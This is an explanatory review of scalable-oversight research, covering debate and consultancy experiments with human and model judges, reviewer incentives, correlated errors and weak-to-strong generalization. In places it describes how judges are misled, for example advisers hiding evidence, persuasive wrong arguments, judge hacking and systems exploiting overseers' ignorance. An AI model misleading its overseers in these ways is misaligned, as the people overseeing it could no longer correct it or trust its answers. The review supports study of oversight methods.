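Mixing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another test, that share rose slightly. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate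 models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

Similar training data is a plausible cause of correlated errors, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key would also produce them. Consistency checks expose a shared error only when both models contradict themselves. If both accept a false claim and reject its opposite, the checks cannot distinguish their agreement from agreement on a true claim.

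### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Hardwig and Goldman wrote about human experts, and philosophers disagree about whether the same reasons for deference apply to AI. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. They allow that a person who properly uses an accurate system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an authority.

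Rico Hauswald, by contrast, defends the idea of artificial authorities in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). One objection is that an authority has beliefs and intends to pass them on, which an AI system does not. Hauswald answers that people also learn from human authorities in ways that do not fit this description. For example, a historian who reads a dead astronomer's private notes can rely on the astronomer's expertise, even though the astronomer never meant to share it.

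The best argument for treating AI systems as authorities is their results. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can answer new questions in it correctly. If answers can stand in for beliefs, current models meet that standard in many fields, and a layperson who overruled them because the models lack understanding would make more mistakes. The best argument against is that understanding matters most where there is no record to go by. A doctor who knows why a drug works may foresee that it will harm an unusual patient, while a system's accuracy on ordinary patients is weak evidence of how it will do with that one. On both arguments, an overseer can rely on a system for the kinds of cases on which people have tested it. Its accuracy on those cases is not enough to settle whether she should defer to it on new kinds.

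### Credence goods

An expert who knows the answer may still profit from giving a different one. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. A driver whose car runs well after a major repair does not know whether a minor one would have been enough. The garage can do too much, do too little, or charge for work it never did. In a field experiment that Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel published in 2020, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and more than a quarter of them recommended treatment.

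Liability makes a seller answer for a problem he fails to fix, so it discourages doing too little. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment he received, though not whether he needed it. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage $20 and a major one $60. If it charges $50 and $90, it earns $30 either way and has no reason to lie about which one the car needs. Without verifiability, it could do the minor repair and charge $90. In theory, either rule alone can make the market work well. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in 2011 in an experiment with 936 participants and found that liability helped greatly and verifiability hardly at all.

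Liability and verifiability both carry over to AI only in part. Liability needs someone who can eventually show that the output was wrong, and a knowledge gap makes that difficult. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. Overseers can verify from a log which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether the task required it.

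Second opinions deter overtreatment because customers can leave if another expert recommends a cheaper treatment. A second opinion from a human expert is expensive because the expert has to examine the problem afresh, while one from an AI model costs very little. Asking a second model from another company may well expose an answer that serves the first company's interests, but it is much less likely to expose a mistake that both models make.

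Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the motive to exaggerate. In a 2014 study, Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng sent trained test patients to Chinese hospitals and found that doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often if the patient said he would buy the medicine elsewhere. A company can do the same with AI by having one supplier's system decide what work is needed and another's carry it out. This is probably the easiest of the four remedies to transfer, because the buyer does not have to judge the output, but it too leaves honest errors uncorrected.

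### Why reliable AI makes vigilance expensive

Human overseers also need a reason to make an effort. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School show that giving them one becomes more expensive as AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything is almost always right, so paying her for accuracy gives her little reason to check the AI's work.

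Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result that covers Bastani and Cachon's as a special case, and a simple version of their model shows how it works. An AI system is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, catches a wrong output with probability *e*, and bears a cost of *e*²/2 dollars, so that full attention costs her 50 cents per output. The employer cannot see her effort and pays her *R* dollars for each output that turns out to be correct. Her expected gain is

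*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2,

which is largest at *e* = *Rp*. To make her catch 80% of the errors, the employer has to set *R* at 0.8/*p*.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Damage per uncaught error at which review pays off for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | about $100 |
| 1% | $80 | about $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $800 | about $1 million |

The reviewer's effort costs her 32 cents per output in every row. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents 8 errors in 1,000 outputs, so it is worth the cost if an uncaught error does more than $40 of damage. But the employer has to pay about $80 per output for it, so he gains only if the damage exceeds about $10,000. If the damage is between those two figures, the oversight is worth its cost but the employer doesn't buy it.

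According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms in this position may delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In the model, even the last option can make financial sense. Suppose an uncaught error costs $5,000. A system with a 1% error rate then costs $50 per output without review, or $100 with a reviewer who catches everything. With a 10% error rate, such a reviewer costs only $10, so the worse system is cheaper to use.

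These figures assume that the reviewer cares only about money and effort, that she knows how often the AI errs, that the employer can eventually tell which outputs were correct, and that pay cannot fall below zero. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines workers who misjudge the AI's error rate. If the employer could pay the reviewer 50 cents for each correct output and fine her $79.50 for each wrong one, she would make the same effort at a 1% error rate for 34 cents on average, though few people would take such a job. More elaborate bonus schemes might also cost less than the table suggests. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, however, their general lower bound only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

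The most important assumption here, that full attention catches every error, is false when the knowledge gap is large. If full attention caught only 30% of errors, the employer would have to pay $267 instead of $80 to get the same effort from the reviewer at a 1% error rate, and the reviewer would still catch only 24% of errors.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer puts a known error into 5% of the outputs and pays $16 for each one the reviewer corrects, she again chooses an effort of 0.8. This costs him 64 cents per output in bonuses, however rarely the AI errs on its own. Such incentives can have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing the incentives improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks. The planted errors must resemble real ones closely enough that the reviewer cannot tell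 them apart without checking. The employer can reuse the AI's past mistakes for this, but only those that somebody has caught.

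## Experiments with people judging AI arguments

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong answers from a system that knows more than they do. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They tested one of the simplest forms of oversight, in which people chat with the model and then decide what to believe.

### A conversation with an unreliable assistant

Ten people from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but they had only five minutes, so they had to rely on a language-model assistant that had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and another 100 without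 it.

| | MMLU (exam questions) | QuALITY (five-minute limit) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert level | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. The model's help narrowed people's gap to expert level from 33 points to 15 on MMLU and from 45 to 17 on QuALITY. No experts took part. Bowman and colleagues marked the answers against existing keys and took the expert scores from earlier publications. The 90% expert score for MMLU is an estimate of what a panel of specialists would achieve.

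On exam questions, participants said they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. They also reported putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. On the stories, they said they asked for a quotation and looked it up.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which techniques worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the model, so they already had the knowledge that the design requires participants to lack. Excluding them made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

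Participants could also be badly overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, but 19% of those answers were wrong.

### What people already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers, although they should have led to better ones if questioning the model exposed its errors. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

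By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions knows about 43% of the answers, if she guesses the rest. If she instead accepts the model's answers to the remaining 57%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, she scores 75.6%, close to the participants' 75.4%. The match may be a coincidence, since the model probably did worse on questions that people also found hard. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, whatever the participants' strategy. Still, participants could have reached this score without catching any of the model's errors by questioning it.

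On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between the length of a conversation and its result. Participants could check the model's claims against the story, so they probably did catch some of its errors.

A gain that comes from people's own knowledge shrinks as models learn what people know. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), where most participants had little knowledge to contribute. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

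In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, before and after chatting with a model. The model's answers were right for three of each person's four questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's answers. After the chat, they answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, and incorrectly on roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right.

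Even those 72 successes were partly due to the model's inconsistency. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In another 40, participants noticed a contradiction, worked out the answer from the model's replies to different questions, or both. It would be much harder to detect errors this way if a model made the same mistake every time.

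Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before they started chatting. Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit, but these participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative, but it is a reason to test two-sided arguments further.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes, and were paid $17.50 per question. They first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so on average neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Experts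 had judged only about 40% of the points likely to help.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms those may then trust the conclusion too. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen one. Ten people are too few to show that the answers did harm, but an overseer could form her own view before looking at the system's with little extra effort.

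### Hiding the text from the judge

Experiments on debate usually create a knowledge gap by withholding a story from the judge. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story and the other defends a wrong one. The judge decides from their arguments and the passages they quote. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser arguing for one answer. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%.

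In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, far too little time to read it. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the passages the writers quoted. Adding the writers' arguments to those passages did not help.

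One possible reason was that the writers had not answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes and allowed them to abstain. The judges answered 72.2% of the questions correctly with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the payment rules made wrong answers costly, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no clear difference.

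Later experiments hid the story from the judge and allowed a longer exchange. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired experienced debaters, including members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the errors in consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point out what the other side omits.

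Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without the story or any arguments, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Letting judges comment between rounds made little difference.

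Both experiments also support the idea that skill at arguing is safer when the arguer faces an opponent. Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better with human debaters than with the less skilled AI debaters of 2023, while consultancy worked worse with humans than with AI. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, model judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies.

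The early and late results may be compatible. Parrish and colleagues' judges had quotations whether or not they saw arguments, while Khan and colleagues' judges had no information about the story when they scored 60%. Some of the 28-point gain may therefore come from the quotations rather than the arguments. The comparison with consultancy is a better test of debate itself, because the adviser can also present evidence.

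However, hiding a text from the judge is a poor model of missing expertise, because she lacks only information. She can read English and understands why characters in stories act as they do, so once a debater quotes the decisive paragraph, she can see what it means. A layperson who reads the decisive paragraph of a physics paper may not understand it, and if the debaters disagree about its meaning, she cannot settle the dispute by rereading it. The debaters in these experiments also know that the answer is somewhere in the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which mostly concerns model judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally cover several abilities, such as reasoning and factual knowledge.

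### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to create such a gap by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. Each question consisted of a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output was correct. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in eight of the ten debates in each pilot. They were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and in nine of the ten in the second.

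The researchers then dropped the project, mainly because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. They did not count the result against debate, because they took the judges' high accuracy in consultancies as a sign that the test was invalid. The experiment was meant to represent a system that can exploit people's ignorance, and such a system should have fooled the judges fairly often when acting as an adviser that defends the wrong answer half the time.

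One of the programs counted how many sentences in a text begin with the word "I". For the text "Hello world" the correct answer is 0, but one adviser had to argue for 1. When the judge asked why, the adviser cited the program's "abstract logic", which the judge took as a sign that it had no evidence. Other judges worked through the program by hand. An adviser in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5.

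The researchers tried harder questions and a different model, Claude 3 Opus, but it refused to help if the instructions suggested misleading anyone. On easy questions, it sometimes switched sides and argued for the correct answer. On hard questions, the debater with the correct answer also made mistakes, so judges could not treat inconsistency as a sign of a wrong answer.

The judges could also search the web, but they rarely did. They did not know enough to tell what was worth looking up, and some searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the program. The researchers found the lack of searching discouraging, because if a judge has no outside information, a debater could in principle invent rules of programming to fit its answer.

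Developers train commercial models to be honest, which makes it difficult to study dishonest advice. The researchers suggested using a model without this training, or training one to mislead people persuasively.

### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges who already had strong beliefs about the topic. They recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it, and had them judge factual claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy.

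Judges who accepted the consensus and judges who were sceptical of it were both more accurate after debates than after consultancies, with a larger benefit for the first group. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely after debates. Among judges who accepted the consensus but were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate. Among sceptics who were right both times, it rose by 10.4% after consultancy and 16.7% after debate. The effect on confidence matters even when the verdict stays the same, because an overseer who becomes surer of a false claim is less likely to seek further advice.

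These claims are easier to assess because the judges had lived through the pandemic and had probably heard many of the arguments before. Recchia, with Gareth Tan and two others, has since examined free-form debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

### Claims outside the judges' expertise

Carro and colleagues gave judges claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. The model had an advantage because it knew more than ordinary people, not because any text was hidden from the judges. The experiment is therefore closer than the earlier ones to the situation that oversight methods are meant for.

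The claims covered ten topics, such as nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims. In the aircraft example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second, which is false. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs so that they could measure how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

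After stating their confidence, participants read a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, or questioned a single adviser for three rounds. They then answered again. The five experiments involved 507 people, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone and answered the same question twice.

| | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
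| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The judges in the debate condition started at 41% accuracy, below the 50% they would have got by guessing, because those with a false general belief chose the right specific claim only 20% of the time. This makes the gain harder to interpret, since a debate that only confused the judges into guessing would also have raised their accuracy to 50%.

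The changes of mind suggest that the debates did more than confuse people. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one (11%). Confused people would have switched at similar rates in both directions, as they roughly did in consultancy, where 16 of 39 people switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%). The adviser was persuasive whichever side it took. People's confidence also rose from 57 to 73 points out of 100 after consultancy, although they were no more accurate.

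An accuracy of 57.6% is still far from reliable oversight. Of the 92 judges, 53 were right, seven more than expected from coin tosses. With so few judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 67%. Some of the other participants also judged a debate before discussing it with anyone. Including them brings the number of judges to 324, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. It is fairly safe to say that the debates helped, but about four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

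Most of these errors came from people who started with a false general belief. In the main debate condition, these people were right 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for people who started with a true general belief.

Some of what people learn from a debate may carry over to other questions on the same topic. People who read a debate about one claim and then answered a related question were right 58.4% of the time. This is close to the result for the original question, but Carro and colleagues could not rule out that it was due to chance.

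### Combining several verdicts

The best result in these experiments, 65.3%, came from simulated votes in which more confident judges had more weight. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants into groups of three afterwards, putting together people who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided. This is a reasonable way to test a voting rule, because real voters don't need to talk to one another either. But it reuses the same participants, so it does not provide separate evidence that debate works.

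Voting helped much less when most of a group shared a false belief. After the debate, these groups chose the right answer 44.4% of the time, even with weighted votes, compared with 86.1% for groups in which most people held the true belief. An overseer who does not know the truth cannot tell which kind of group she has.

Discussing the debates did not measurably improve participants' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

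Confidence was more useful for filtering verdicts. In a pooled analysis, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An overseer could accept only these verdicts and send the rest for a more expensive check. But that would leave 72% of cases undecided, and a quarter of the verdicts she accepted would still be wrong.

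### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models less capable than the debaters. Results varied by model. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

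The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate "but Weaker AI Models Do Not". This contrast is partly due to differences in the judges' initial accuracy. Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so it had little to gain, and even after its drop it was right far more often than the human judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to adopt a general belief that was false half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, a gain similar to that of the human judges, but Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

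Model judges differed clearly from people when they voted. No voting rule produced a significant gain for the models, even with seven judges instead of three. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of the drop came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief.

The answer key also adds uncertainty, for both people and models. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims using sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked them. One statement marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a judge who knew the subject well might reasonably have chosen the other answer.

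### Questions with known answers

The researchers know the answers in all of these experiments, so they can compare methods fairly and show that a method fails. The failures probably carry over to harder cases. If people with 20 minutes and the web cannot do better than accepting GPT-4's answers on contract law, they are unlikely to do better on questions that no lawyer can answer.

Successes carry over less well to open research questions. People usually know an answer because someone has found convincing evidence for it, which the debater defending that answer can present. On an open question, the honest debater may have only weak evidence, or evidence that only a few specialists can recognise as strong.

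Experimenters also decide how often someone argues for the wrong answer. In most debate experiments, a judge hears equal cases for a right and a wrong answer, with no hint about which is the system's own answer. In practice, she would often know the system's answer and that it is usually right. Suppose a system gets 96 of 100 answers right, and a judge picks the correct side of a debate 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' judges did. If she overruled the system whenever she found the other side more convincing, she would correct between three and four of its four errors but reject 11 or 12 of its 96 right answers. Her verdicts would be right 88% of the time, compared with 96% if she approved every answer.

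The same judge could still be useful if she used the debate to decide which answers should get an expensive second check. About 23% of the answers she disagreed with would be wrong, compared with 4% of all answers and less than 1% of those she agreed with. If her accuracy were 57.6%, this would hardly work, because only about 5% of the answers she disagreed with would be wrong.

Experiments with fixed answers leave out other parts of oversight. Judges choose between two options, one of which is correct, so they never have to recognize when both are wrong or when the question doesn't cover what someone wanted to know. They also don't judge decisions about themselves, so the experiments don't test whether a person affected by a decision could contest it.

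Carro and colleagues did not test judge hacking, because their debaters defended assigned claims and could not choose the ones on which people are easiest to mislead. The debaters in their human experiments also did not know what the judges believed, whereas a system that had talked to the same overseer for months might know that overseer's beliefs very well.

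## Experiments with weaker models in the place of people

Most recent experiments on oversight use a language model as the judge, usually one that is smaller or older than the model it oversees. One reason is cost. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used 1,152 questions and ran about five million model calls. Getting just one human answer to each question would have cost about $20,000 in total, at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the model it oversees, which is hard to do with people.

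These results carry over to people only if people and models react to arguments in similar ways. The same methods need to help both judge well, and the same tricks need to fool both, though their accuracy can differ. This similarity matters less if the overseer will be a model in practice. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human rater, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes using each generation of models to judge the next as a natural way to develop them.

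### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, including mathematics, logic and the science questions from GPQA, the judge saw the same material as the debaters, so any gap between debaters and judge came from the models' abilities. The ninth task used images.

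Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone:

- With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. All of them did better still when they could read the article themselves.
- With nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse than on its own. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it was judging its equal and therefore says little about oversight.
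- With images, there was no clear difference.

The benefit was thus largest where the debaters could quote something the judge had not read, as in the earlier experiments with people and hidden stories. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

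Kenton and colleagues also tested cases in which the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use such systems. On the questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. When it argued alone, it convinced the judges about equally well whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

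### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. A strong model answers a question, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. Neither copy has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its answer without a critic.

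They score the judge in a way that gives no credit for approving everything. Let *c* be the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *m* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *f* the number of right answers it rejects. Its score on wrong answers is

2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score on right answers and its F1 score on wrong answers. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

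The authors first tested five pairs of models on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics:

| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
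| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate beat the one-sided defence there. Debate also beat the bare answer in only four of them. The exception is mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with no arguments and 0.746 after a debate, so the critic only reversed the drop in score that the defence had caused.

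In the original five pairs, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate did nothing, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was 0.7 points better. Where debate did help, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The more familiar explanation, that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, doesn't explain the difference, because this was true of every strong model, including those in the two pairs where debate did nothing.

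*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a programming task in which a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. Each point in a tree-shaped network is given a count of itself and every point below it, and the program had to build a tree of *n* points whose counts add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when every other point hangs directly from the top one, but the program only refused totals below *n*. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree of three points cannot have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

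In another case, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, though the program had no such rule, and accepted the program. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own check of the work in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Even the successes may involve less checking than the reviews suggest. In the later version of the post, the larger Qwen judge's recall on programming (the share of cases of a given kind that it recognised) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably accepting the critic's view without checking it much of the time. Although such a judge benefits from an honest critic,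 it has little protection from a dishonest one. One reader of the post objected that scalable oversight needs to test adversarial debate, and that leaving the critic free to agree makes the method a more elaborate grader instead.

The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a simpler instruction cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Rebuttals after the critic's first message added nothing measurable.

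### Learning from a weaker teacher

A judge can also shape a model by supplying the labels on which it trains. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what a strong model learns from a weak one's labels, mistakes included. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
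3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could have reached.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − small model's score) / (best score − small model's score).

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that reproduced all of the small model's mistakes would recover none of the gap.

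Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for keeping to its own predictions where they conflicted with the labels. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own level. The method did worst on the task closest to human oversight, predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

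Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the large model has already learned. For example, it has learned from its pretraining text what a favourable review looks like, so the labels only have to indicate which question to answer. It also has trouble copying a smaller model's mistakes, and larger student models copied fewer of them.

Both advantages may disappear when people are the teachers. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may easily predict what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. A model that learned to do this would give people's answers instead of better ones. The training text also contains many correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only the model can solve, so that knowledge may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues warn that both differences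 could make their results too optimistic.

Later researchers kept the three steps, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes, but found clearer limits. In an image recognition experiment in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the student recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap as the teacher became weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student from the teacher's quality, and warns against training for too long on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen that when the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they absorbed the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

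### Measuring the gap in Elo points

These experiments compare particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for a general relationship between the size of the gap and the chance of successful oversight. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a probability of winning. If an overseer has a rating of *G* and its opponent one of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

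1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

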